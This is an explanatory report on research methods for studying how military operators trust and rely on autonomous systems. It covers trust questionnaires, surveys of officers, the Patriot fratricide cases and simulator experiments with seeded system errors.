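# Collecting empirical data on warfighters who use autonomous systems: methods and research questions

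## Why armed forces want data on how operators use autonomous systems

Autonomous systems are machines that choose their own actions within a task, without continuous human control. Armed forces use them, or are preparing to use them, to scout, carry supplies, clear minefields and, with some weapons, select and attack targets. People remain involved throughout. For example, someone launches a drone, watches the screen and decides whether to act on the software's output. The American military calls members of the armed forces who operate, supervise or fight beside these systems "warfighters". "Operator" is the more exact term for someone who is using the system.

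Researchers want to know how operators use autonomous systems and whether missions go better as a result. Armed forces need data on the operators as well as the machines because testing a machine by itself cannot answer these questions. A crew may ignore an accurate detector or follow an inaccurate one, and in either case the detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how the crew will perform.

### Automated, autonomous and learning systems

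An automated system follows fixed rules. One example is the American Patriot missile defence system, whose software classifies objects in the air and, in automatic mode, can fire at those it classifies as threats. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the Patriot as highly automated.

An autonomous system has more latitude. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a ground vehicle that delivers cargo by finding its own route, keeping to the road and avoiding traffic and dropped objects. If it detects a construction crew ahead, it might pull over and signal for a remote operator, who steers it past the crew before it resumes driving itself. Because the vehicle can switch between autonomous driving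 and human control during a trip, anyone who studies its operators needs to know when it was in each mode.

A learning system's behaviour comes from trained models and can change through retraining, updates or learning in use. Software that uses a model trained on labelled images to pick out vehicles in drone video is a learning system, even though it doesn't move anything. Autonomy and learning are separate properties. In the department's example, the cargo vehicle's camera software might use machine learning while its route planner follows rules that programmers wrote.

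Outside the research literature, people routinely conflate the terms for autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The official American definition, which the Department of Defense repeats in its guidebook, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A Patriot battery in automatic mode arguably fits this definition, even though it follows fixed rules. A useful study will therefore describe what the machine did and what the operator still had to decide, rather than rely on the label.

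### Trust and reliance

A commonly used definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of research on automation, which Konaev and colleagues quote. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goal" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine. An operator who has time to check every answer, or who loses nothing by a mistake, has little need for trust. These conditions also make trust hard to study, because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to the dangers of combat.

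Reliance is what an operator does with a system: whether they use it, and whether they accept or override its output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who distrusts an aid may follow it anyway because only four seconds are left to act, or because a superior ordered it. Another may trust the aid but leave it switched off to save the battery.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the current conditions. A detector may deserve much trust in daylight and very little in fog. Overreliance means accepting the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it, or not using it, when it is right. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. A researcher has to measure both to judge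 whether trust is calibrated.

Konaev and colleagues collect evidence that people rely on automation both too much and too little. In one simulator study, 25 pilots received a false engine-fire warning while the other engine readings were normal, and every one of them shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55 percent of the errors that the automation did not flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. Underreliance often develops when people expect a lot of a machine, see it err, and then trust it less than its record warrants. But much of this research concerned automation that runs on scripted rules, and it is hard to predict whether systems that learn will make people more trusting or more wary.

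Overreliance on automation has killed people. On 2 April 2003, after a mission over Baghdad, two US Navy F/A-18s approached an area of central Iraq with Patriot batteries. The Patriot system classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile. A tactical director ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, it fired a few seconds later, destroying the aircraft and killing its pilot. Investigators partly blamed uncritical trust in automation.

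Konaev and colleagues use the case to show how several influences on trust can combine. The operators were young, junior in rank and under stress, and they feared Iraqi chemical attacks. Their training had given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones and missiles, and the air defence culture of the time encouraged confidence in the technology. A questionnaire about the operators' personal attitudes would have captured only some of these influences. The case also shows that operators can rely on a system without pressing "accept". The order was to make the launchers ready, and the engagement followed from the mode the system was in.

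### An invented example: two operators and 100 calls

In an invented example, a recognition aid calls each of 100 vehicles hostile or not hostile, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Two operators see the same calls and accept or reject each one. Operator A, who rates the aid higher on a trust questionnaire, accepts 79 of the right calls and 16 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 72 of the right calls and 4 of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong call makes the right decision, and one who rejects a right call makes an error.

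| | Operator A | Operator B | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted (of 80) | 79 | 72 | 80 |
| Right calls rejected | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong calls accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong calls rejected | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions** | **83** | **88** | **80** |

A makes 79 + 4 = 83 correct decisions and B makes 72 + 16 = 88, against 80 for the aid alone, so A, the more trusting operator, does worse than B. An operator improves on the aid only by rejecting more wrong calls than right ones. A rejects 4 wrong calls and 1 right one, which yields 3 more correct decisions than the aid alone. B rejects 16 wrong calls and 8 right ones, which yields 8 more.

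Without ground truth, meaning an independent record of which vehicles were hostile, the log shows only that A accepted 95 calls and B accepted 76. Nobody can tell from those totals whether either operator accepted the right calls. One officer might conclude that A had taken to the new equipment and that B needed more training. Another, who knew from earlier tests that the aid was right about 80 percent of the time, might notice that B's acceptance rate was close to that figure and call it good calibration. But an operator who accepted 76 calls at random would have the same acceptance rate and make about 66 correct decisions on average, far fewer than the aid alone.

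The example simplifies by counting all errors as equal. In practice, firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are different kinds of disaster, and a commander may accept many false alarms to avoid one or the other.

It also holds the aid constant. Suppose a software update raises the aid's accuracy to 95 right calls in 100, and both operators keep accepting right and wrong calls at their old rates. A would then average 94.8 correct decisions and B 89.5, while accepting everything would give 95. The ranking has reversed although neither operator has changed. B's caution led to more correct decisions with the old software but leads to fewer with the new, so a finding that B is the better operator would hold only for the old version.

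### Where the demand for field data comes from

Little American military research dealt with trust directly at the start of the decade. Konaev and colleagues at CSET reviewed public budget documents for fiscal year 2020 covering research by the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They reported in 2021 that the word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 percent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (about 4 percent).

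A word search is a crude measure, and they acknowledged that other programmes covered related subjects such as reliability, transparency and explainability, but those are features of the machine. In their view, defence researchers were trying to build trust into the system while paying less attention to the people who would have to trust it. One reason was that trust is abstract and hard to measure.

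Most of the existing research on trust came from closely controlled laboratories, and some of its results were hard to reconcile. In simulations of a robotic mule that accompanies an infantry squad, participants trusted the robot less when it made errors, even when it displayed more information about its reasoning. Showing the robot's uncertainty did not increase trust either, although other researchers had found that machines seem more trustworthy when they convey uncertainty. Findings on national attitudes, which did not come from soldiers at work, also varied between studies. In a global survey, 70 percent of Chinese respondents said that they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent of Americans, but in earlier research on attitudes to robots, Americans were the most positive group.

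The agenda that Konaev and colleagues drew up in response began with research under operational conditions, to test whether laboratory findings hold there. They also wanted joint studies with allied countries, since a coalition whose members trust machines to different degrees may coordinate badly. The rest of the agenda covered how trust interacts with transparency, explanation, uncertainty, system reliability and workload, meaning the mental demand a task places on the operator. Their military example of workload was a convoy in which some of the trucks drive themselves. The remaining soldiers have more sensing and deciding to do, and there is evidence that people make more automation errors when they are busy.

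Parts of that agenda are unfinished. In September 2025 the Department of Defense described its models and measures of human-autonomy teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Its guidebook is for people who test machines that act physically, so it does not cover a stand-alone decision aid like the one in the invented example. Military Times reported that an Army Research Laboratory study of autonomous reconnaissance also called for further research on trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load.

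Armed forces also want this data because of policy. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see the system's status. The services must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Demonstrating that operators exercise judgment, or understand the controls, seems to require data on operators.

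The directive does not quite require anyone to collect data on operators, however. Its testing section, partly reprinted in the Department of Defense's guidebook, requires programmes to collect "system data" after initial operational testing and to check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. A programme could plausibly meet these requirements with logs of the machine alone. The directive also exempts unarmed platforms, which include most scouting robots and supply trucks.

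The text of DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that it was last updated in January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue a new update and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest known, though the department may already have a newer version.

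A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary with questions about the risks of a hurried update. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from AI decision aids' targeting recommendations. A proper answer would require evidence on how often operators accept bad recommendations.

The number of people operating autonomous systems seems likely to grow. A Pentagon team called Project Agincourt is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and on 30 November 2026 the team's leaders set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army plans to speed up fielding of autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, including combat vehicles, resupply boats, breaching equipment and reconnaissance systems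 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026).

Practice lags behind these plans. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by retired Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, summarised in Military Times. According to the same article, a brigade cannot use these machines in quantity if each one needs a soldier's continuous control. Reliance will therefore matter more as numbers rise, because a soldier who supervises six vehicles will check less of what each one does than a soldier who supervises one.

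Faster approvals add to the need for data on operators. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated that delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also set a goal of cutting some approvals for tested systems to days or weeks. That leaves little time to study operators before approval, so armed forces will have to learn more from how operators use the systems afterward.

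It is uncertain whether anyone will collect the data. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from 10 of them for an October 2026 report. Three of the 10 did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the fraction is a poor guide to the other 290 or so. Still, a team unsure whether monitoring will happen has probably not designed its logs to record what operators accepted and what they overrode.

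### The questions and the evidence

Data on operators should answer six questions:

1. Does an operator's trust rise and fall with the reliability of the system?
2. Does the way operators rely on the system improve results, compared with the operator or the system working alone?
3. How do trust and reliance change as operators gain experience?
4. Do trust and reliance differ between individuals and between units?
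5. Do they hold up under stress and when communications fail?
6. What happens to them when the system changes?

Researchers can use four kinds of evidence. Self-reports are operators' answers in interviews or on rating scales for trust and workload. In controlled experiments, usually run in a simulator, researchers set the conditions and therefore know the right answers. In field trials, researchers collect data while a unit uses the equipment on a range or in an exercise, with real weather and radios. Operational records are the logs, reports and investigations produced during ordinary use and combat. Operators in those settings face the vulnerability described in Lee and See's definition of trust, but the ground truth is often missing.

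## Questionnaires and surveys of service members

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually study it by asking people about it. To get a number, they use a scale, which is a set of statements that respondents rate, for example from 1 to 7. The researchers then average the ratings into a score. Scales are inexpensive, take minutes to fill in and can cover equipment that nobody has built yet. In *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) put the number of published surveys of trust in machines at more than 60 and warn that the evidence behind them varies widely.

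### How researchers build a trust scale

Developers start by writing far more statements than they need. Kristin Schaefer, who built a scale for trust in robots, started with 172 candidates and used experiments and expert opinion to cut them to 40. The most widely used scale comes from a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and was published in a journal in 2000. According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study led by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, Jian's team found two clusters among the words that people link to trust in machines, one of trust and one of distrust, and drew 12 statements from them.

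Next, the developers give the statements to a few hundred people and look for answers that rise and fall together. Factor analysis explains these patterns with a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. In the simplest model, a person's answer to a statement equals their level of trust multiplied by a number called the loading, plus some error. A statement with a loading near 1 follows the factor closely. Developers usually drop statements with loadings near 0 because they have little to do with the factor. If a single factor cannot account for the answers, the scale is measuring more than one thing. Careful researchers explore the structure in one sample and check it in another.

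They also calculate reliability, which here means consistency between the statements. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Twelve statements with an average correlation of 0.57 have an alpha of 0.94. Three statements need an average correlation of about 0.92 to reach 0.97, and by then they are close to being one statement written three ways. A high alpha is evidence that the answers hang together. They might hang together because they all reflect trust, or because they all reflect a general liking for gadgets.

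A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers can check whether scores correlate with related measures, whether people score a good system higher than a bad one, and whether scores predict what people do afterwards. Validation studies most often leave out the last check, although commanders have the most reason to care about behaviour.

### The main scales

| Scale | Statements | Answers | A typical statement, paraphrased |
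|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | 1 to 7 | The system misleads people |
| Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40, or 14 in the short form | 0 to 100 percent | How often people will be able to depend on the robot |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | 1 to 7 | I know what the system cannot do |

For more than 20 years, researchers used the Jian scale on all kinds of machines with relatively little validation. The scale scores 46 percent on the good-practice checklist in *Trust in Automation* (2025), part of the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of scales for research on robots. It loses marks because Jian and colleagues did not define trust and had fewer than the standard ten respondents per candidate statement.

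The CSIRO team's work fills some of the gap. They recruited 902 American adults online for four studies. In the first two, 540 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an app for medical diagnosis, and rated it on the Jian scale. The descriptions varied in whether the system performed well or treated its users fairly. Trust was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems, and the scale's alpha was 0.94. These effects are large, but the respondents had just read whether the system was good. An operator has to work that out from the machine's behaviour, often without learning which of its answers were wrong.

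The studies also found two factors in the Jian scale, roughly matching the trust and distrust statements. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has likewise re-analysed human-machine trust data with two factors instead of one. Combining trust and distrust into a single score can hide the difference between an operator with strong, conflicting views and one with no opinion. Researchers normally reverse the answers to the five distrust statements and average all 12, so the first operator, answering 6 to every statement, scores 4.3, and the second, answering 4 throughout, scores 4.0. The second factor may be only a by-product of the reversed wording, as the CSIRO team acknowledge. Reporting the two halves separately requires no extra data and avoids having to decide whether it is.

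Schaefer's scale is unusual in that respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be, for example, reliable, unresponsive or part of the team. In principle, researchers could check calibration directly by comparing the estimate for "reliable" with the robot's actual record. They can't do this with the total score, since it also includes whether the robot is friendly. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) notes that Schaefer reported 14 items for the short form but identified only 11 of them in the paper. Two teams that both claim to use the short form may therefore be asking different questions.

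TOAST came out of defence testing. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published it in 2020, and several of them worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US government-funded research centre. Four of TOAST's statements cover how well the respondent understands the system, and five cover how well it performs. Wojton and colleagues tested it on one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample, and found the same two factors in both. The scores also predicted scores on related measures. The understanding statements suit military use, because an operator who knows a system's limits is more likely to notice when it reaches them. But respondents rate their own understanding, so someone who wrongly believes they know the limits will score well.

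None of the three is specific to weapons, and the Army has developed its own questionnaire for autonomous ones.

### Short forms and altered scales

The Jian scale has twelve statements, too many to answer in the middle of a task, so researchers tend to use it only at the end. They therefore can't observe trust falling after an error and recovering. To address this, the CSIRO team cut the scale to three statements: that the respondent is confident in the system, that it is reliable, and that the respondent can trust it. In their third and fourth studies, with 362 people, the short form separated good systems from bad ones and predicted people's stated intentions about as well as the full scale did.

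All three statements concern either performance or trust in general, and none mentions integrity, meaning whether the system acts fairly and in line with its user's goals. Scores on the short form still fell when the researchers described a less fair system, so the form can detect a problem but can't identify it. Razin and Alexander recommend short scales for repeated questions during a task and longer ones before and after it, when there is time to ask why the operator trusts the system and in which respects.

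More recent work outside the armed forces shows how shortening a scale can go wrong. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures how far people think an AI system shares their values, which is related to trust but different from it. Its developers used a search algorithm to reduce 13 items to 6, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.96. A high correlation is partly to be expected, since both scores include the same six answers from the same people. In one comparison based on a car scenario, the difference between systems was slightly smaller on the short form and not statistically significant. Researchers who need to detect small changes, such as those after a software update, should check that the short form is sensitive enough.

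The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has more factors. It divides trust in chatbots and similar tools into four: competence, benevolence and integrity, emotional attachment, and perceived risk. The first three resemble the types of trust that Razin and Alexander see researchers converging on. Emotional attachment may matter little for a minefield-clearing robot, although soldiers do become attached to equipment.

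Many teams also rewrite the statements to suit their own system. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looks at how studies have altered the Jian scale, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine its validity. Replacing "the system" with "the drone" for a military version is probably harmless. But if a team drops the distrust statements because a programme office finds them negative, the result is a new scale, and its scores cannot be compared with those from other studies.

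### Do the scores predict behaviour?

The CSIRO studies come closest to showing that trust scores predict whether people will use a system. In the first two, trust scores and a handful of other variables explained more than 70 percent of the variation in people's intention to use the application, with most of the predictive power coming from trust. But the intention questions included whether respondents would follow the system's recommendation, and people answered them just after rating how far they could trust it. Someone who has just given a high trust rating is unlikely to say they would ignore the advice. The researchers also note that people don't always do what they intend, and that the scale still needs testing against actual behaviour.

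Self-reported use is a slightly harder test. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, trust correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI tools. If the relationship is linear, trust accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in reported use. The direction of causation is unclear, since frequent use may lead people to trust a tool.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, compared TOAST scores with real choices. They recruited civilians online for a game in which players sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings. Bullets went to soldiers in combat and casings to a warehouse. An automated assistant called Helper offered to do the sorting, and was right 90 percent of the time for half the players and 60 percent for the rest. Some players read an explanation of how their Helper worked, while others read a text of similar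 length that explained nothing. Of 419 people who started, 294 provided usable data.

In the first round, players decided for each item whether to let Helper sort it or sort it themselves after a one-second delay. In the second, they had to either give Helper four items at a time or sort all four themselves, and they lost between 1 and 100 points for each wrong answer. Players filled in the TOAST questionnaire before the training, after the first round and after the second.

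Trust fell after the first round among players with the 60 percent Helper and held steady among those with the 90 percent one, so scores changed with the reliability players had experienced. After the second round, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose Helper was as reliable as before. Porter and Fealing could not tell whether trust fell because players could no longer intervene in individual cases or because errors now had worse consequences.

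The final TOAST score did not predict reliance. Players sorted by hand more often when the penalty for errors was higher, and Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how steeply each player's choices changed with the penalty. The correlation between this slope and the TOAST score was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The understanding and performance statements, analysed separately, did not predict reliance either.

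This negative result is important, but the study's measure of reliance was odd. A player who always used Helper and a player who never used it would both have a slope of zero, because neither reacted to the penalty. The study therefore does not show whether TOAST predicts how often people use an aid, which is what most readers would take reliance to mean. The players also had little at stake. They earned a dollar for taking part and at most another dollar in bonuses, and 174 of the 294 earned no bonus. They had also learned to tell bullets from casings, so some may have chosen Helper to save effort.

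Porter and Fealing's data support the claim that TOAST detects a drop in trust when a system performs badly. They don't yet support the broader conclusion Porter and Fealing draw, that wider use of TOAST would help researchers predict how users will accept new systems.

### Surveys of people who have not used the system

Another difficulty with most surveys of service members about autonomous weapons is that the respondents have never used one, so they are judging a description or their general idea of such a weapon.

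*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports the best designed of these surveys, an experiment conducted in October 2023 with nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the officers from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, gave each participant nine short scenarios about a war in which American forces use a new AI-enabled technology. He randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including whether it was lethal, how closely humans supervised it, how often it misidentified targets and who regulated it. After each scenario, participants rated their trust in working with the technology on a 5-point scale from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust", producing more than 800 ratings in total.

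Randomising the attributes allows Lushenko to say what caused the ratings to differ. In an ordinary survey, officers who trust supervised systems might have been thinking of reconnaissance drones, and those who distrust autonomous ones might have been thinking of missiles. It would then be impossible to separate the effect of supervision from the effect of lethality. When chance decides each attribute, supervised and autonomous systems are on average alike in everything else, and so are the officers who rate them. The effect of supervision is then simply a difference between two averages. Suppose that scenarios with a supervised system have a mean trust rating of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scenarios with an autonomous one have a mean of 0.45. The difference of 0.15 is the average effect of describing the system as supervised. (These numbers are invented.)

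Officers trusted the technology more when its purpose was not lethal, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. Trust dropped sharply for systems that carried out strikes autonomously. Trust also rose when the system protected American troops, spared civilians, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. Human supervision still increased trust when officers read that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar technology. In explaining their answers, one officer wanted more than 95 percent precision from any strike system without an accountable human, and another would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

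These answers suggest that general trust scales may leave out what officers care about. A short scale about confidence and reliability would not record whether respondents were also weighing legality and civilian deaths.

As Lushenko notes, the sample does not represent the American military. The number of ratings can also make the sample seem larger than it is. If ratings by the same officer correlate at 0.3, 800 ratings, at nine per officer, measure the average level of trust about as precisely as single ratings from 235 officers would. Comparisons between attributes are less affected, because each officer's general optimism or pessimism largely cancels out across their nine ratings.

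In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko attributes this to a generational difference. That may be right, but the comparison is observational, and the groups also differ in rank, command experience and how often they have seen equipment fail. The cadets may therefore become as wary as the senior officers after 20 years of service.

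The cadets' answers are a little worrying if they carry over to real equipment, because operators who tolerate more false identifications in principle may also check fewer identifications in practice. It is not known whether the answers do carry over. A respondent who distrusts a hypothetical weapon loses nothing by being wrong, so the answer doesn't involve the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. The respondent also hasn't seen the system work. In Porter and Fealing's game, players settled into a steady pattern of using Helper after about 15 decisions on average, and by then they could compare their expectations with its actual record. In service, a junior operator may have no choice about whether to switch the system on.

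The war-college ratings are probably more informative about procurement than about operation. Senior officers decide whether to buy a system, which missions to use it for and what rules to attach, so those who say they distrust autonomous strikes may later have to make these decisions about systems that carry them out.

Earlier research studied people closer to the equipment. Lushenko describes a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators in particular contested the finding, which suggests that the people who fly a system and the people who depend on it can trust it to different degrees.

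Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville interviewed 47 active-duty military students from several branches of the armed forces about autonomous systems, and planned to follow the interviews with a questionnaire. According to the university's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, they asked mostly open-ended questions, then transcribed the answers and sorted them into categories. Transparency, usefulness and ease of use made the students more willing to accept a system. Transparency, which included knowing what the system can do and why they were using it, mattered most.

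A statistical test found no significant differences between the branches, and Lisa Matsuyama, the lead author, took this to mean that participants from all branches agreed. The branches may well agree, but 47 interviews are too few to establish it. If four branches had 12 people each, and 10 people in one branch named transparency but only 6 in another did, a standard test of those two branches would still not reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

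It is also unclear whether the transparency that service members ask for would help them. Razin and Alexander call it a myth that more transparency automatically produces more trust. Explanations can add to an operator's workload, and inaccurate ones can push trust in the wrong direction. Sometimes an explanation reassures people even when it explains nothing. The interviews are good evidence of what personnel want to know before they accept a system, but finding out whether that information improves their decisions requires an experiment.

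The Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, about AI and autonomous weapons (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*). The researchers handed out some questionnaires in person after force-on-force exercises, in which units fight each other with simulated weapons, and distributed others online. They wanted to tell engineers which features soldiers would like, how soldiers would use such weapons, and what limits they would place on a weapon's intelligence and autonomy. The published abstract doesn't break down the answers.

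It helps to survey soldiers straight after an exercise, because they have just been tired, hurried and short of information, and can picture using a new weapon in those conditions. Soldiers who answer online may be picturing a weapon they have seen in a film. The two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how much they wanted to take part, so researchers should report their results separately before pooling them. Neither group's answers are evidence of how soldiers would rely on a particular weapon, but they can be very useful to a designer who has yet to decide what to build.

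Surveys of pilots who fly with a fielded automatic system avoid the problem of hypothetical equipment, but they are rare.

### Should testers measure trust at all?

Some researchers in military testing think that "trust" is the wrong target. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, David Tate of the IDA (2021) argues that the word covers several different needs. A commander needs justified confidence that a system is fit to authorise, an operator needs to rely on it at the right moments, and the public wants to know that it stays within ethical limits. One programme to "build trust" cannot meet all of these needs, and Tate criticises official strategies, company executives and the CSET study by Konaev and colleagues for language that suggests it could.

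Tate would rather have testers establish whether a system is trustworthy. By his definition, a system is trustworthy if it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing harm when people use it correctly, and if the people meant to work with it dependably do use it correctly. Because of that last condition, a machine that performs perfectly by itself can still be untrustworthy. His example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom.

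Testers would then write an assurance case, which is an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. For a target-recognition aid, one claim might be that trained operators reject at least 80 percent of the aid's false identifications at night. Testers can check this by watching operators. The operators' average score on a trust scale would add little, because they could score high or low and still reject the false identifications.

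Tate's strongest evidence comes from medicine. In controlled experiments, AI systems that interpret medical images helped doctors identify cancers. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Researchers have attributed the gap to doctors behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment. If behaviour can change that much between the laboratory and the clinic, questionnaire answers are an even less reliable way to predict it.

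Razin and Alexander argue in the ITEA Journal that testers have to measure trust as well. Razin is also at the IDA, and Alexander works for the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. They agree with Tate that trustworthiness is a property of the system and that more trust is not always better. They note that contractors have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should try to find out whether it is justified. Because trust is a state of mind, testers cannot measure it by testing the machine.

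Their main example is the Patriot. In 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but besides the F/A-18 it shot down a British Tornado, killing two airmen. Before the war, the Army had tested it with a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not covered. Razin and Alexander maintain that the operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but didn't because their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it.

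Konaev and colleagues' account of the F/A-18 case suggests that there was less time to think. Whichever account is more accurate, the case is a strong argument for examining trust before a rare failure occurs, because tests seldom include enough of these failures to show how operators will react. Unquestioning confidence among the crews might have been visible beforehand.

However, a high trust score alone would not have revealed a problem. The Patriot had a good record against missiles, so a programme manager could have read high trust as a sign of success. To recognise the danger, someone would have had to ask the crews specifically about friendly aircraft and compare their answers with the much weaker evidence for the system in that area.

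The other reason to measure attitudes is that they determine whether anyone uses the equipment. For *Technology Trust*, Anderson and Mun (2021) interviewed a small group of serving personnel and veterans who had deployed with technology that could injure them if it failed. The interviewees tended to reject new systems in favour of older ones they trusted, and a technology's reputation within the team mattered as much as personal experience. Several had been seriously injured when equipment failed, which Anderson and Mun acknowledge may have biased the answers. Still, if a unit leaves its robots in the truck, there is no record of which outputs its members accept or reject. A log of how often the unit takes the robots out would reveal the problem, and questioning the unit would help explain it.

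Tate concedes much of this. He writes that a system is useless if people ignore it or turn it off, and that a team's performance often depends directly on the operator's willingness to rely on the machine. He regards this willingness as the closest thing to trust in the everyday sense. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with measurements of behaviour and physiology, because a survey captures only what people are aware of. They also cite experiments in which people under stress followed a robot they did not trust. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a trust score adds anything once testers have watched what operators do.

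Tate's argument for measuring behaviour rather than attitudes is stronger when a system is ready to test with its operators and the testers know the right answers. Testers can then observe behaviour directly, and the published evidence that questionnaire scores can substitute for it is poor. Attitudes are more useful earlier, when designers have nothing to test, and wherever use is voluntary. They also help to explain behaviour that testers have already seen. An operator who accepts a false identification needs better information about the aid if they believe it is nearly always right, but fewer tasks if they stopped checking because they had no time.

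A better validation study could settle some of this. Operators would complete a scale, then work with an aid whose errors the researchers know about. The researchers would compare each operator's score with how often the operator accepts the aid when it is right and how often when it is wrong. They would need both rates because a more trusting operator may accept more calls overall and still make more mistakes. None of the validation studies described here ran this comparison with service members.

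## Controlled experiments in simulators and test aircraft

A simulator is the easiest place to compare operators' trust with their behaviour, because researchers write the scenario and so know which of the aid's answers are wrong. On a range, they would need a separate record of every vehicle's position to tell.

### What a simulator allows

Researchers can repeat a simulated mission exactly. Two crews can meet the same enemy on the same road at the same minute, one with an autonomous aid and one without, so the weather can't explain any difference in their performance. Repeating a simulated mission also costs little. According to the U.S. Army's *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions*, soldiers tried out robotic combat vehicles in a video-game environment in 2019 and commented on crew layout, formations, drones and target-recognition aids without using real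 vehicles.

Simulation software can record every click, message and vehicle position on a single clock. With real robots, researchers have to line up separate recordings afterwards, and an error of a few seconds can make an operator seem to react to an event before it happens. The Army Research Laboratory is developing software that synchronises a robot's video with its position and timing data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025).

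The greatest advantage is that researchers can introduce errors on purpose. The false engine-fire warning that fooled all 25 pilots was one of these seeded failures. To seed a failure well, researchers pick a fault that the real system is prone to, such as mistaking a tractor for an armoured vehicle in fog. They place it where an attentive operator could detect it, because an undetectable error doesn't test judgement. They also include a matching moment when the system is right, and vary the order of the two between participants.

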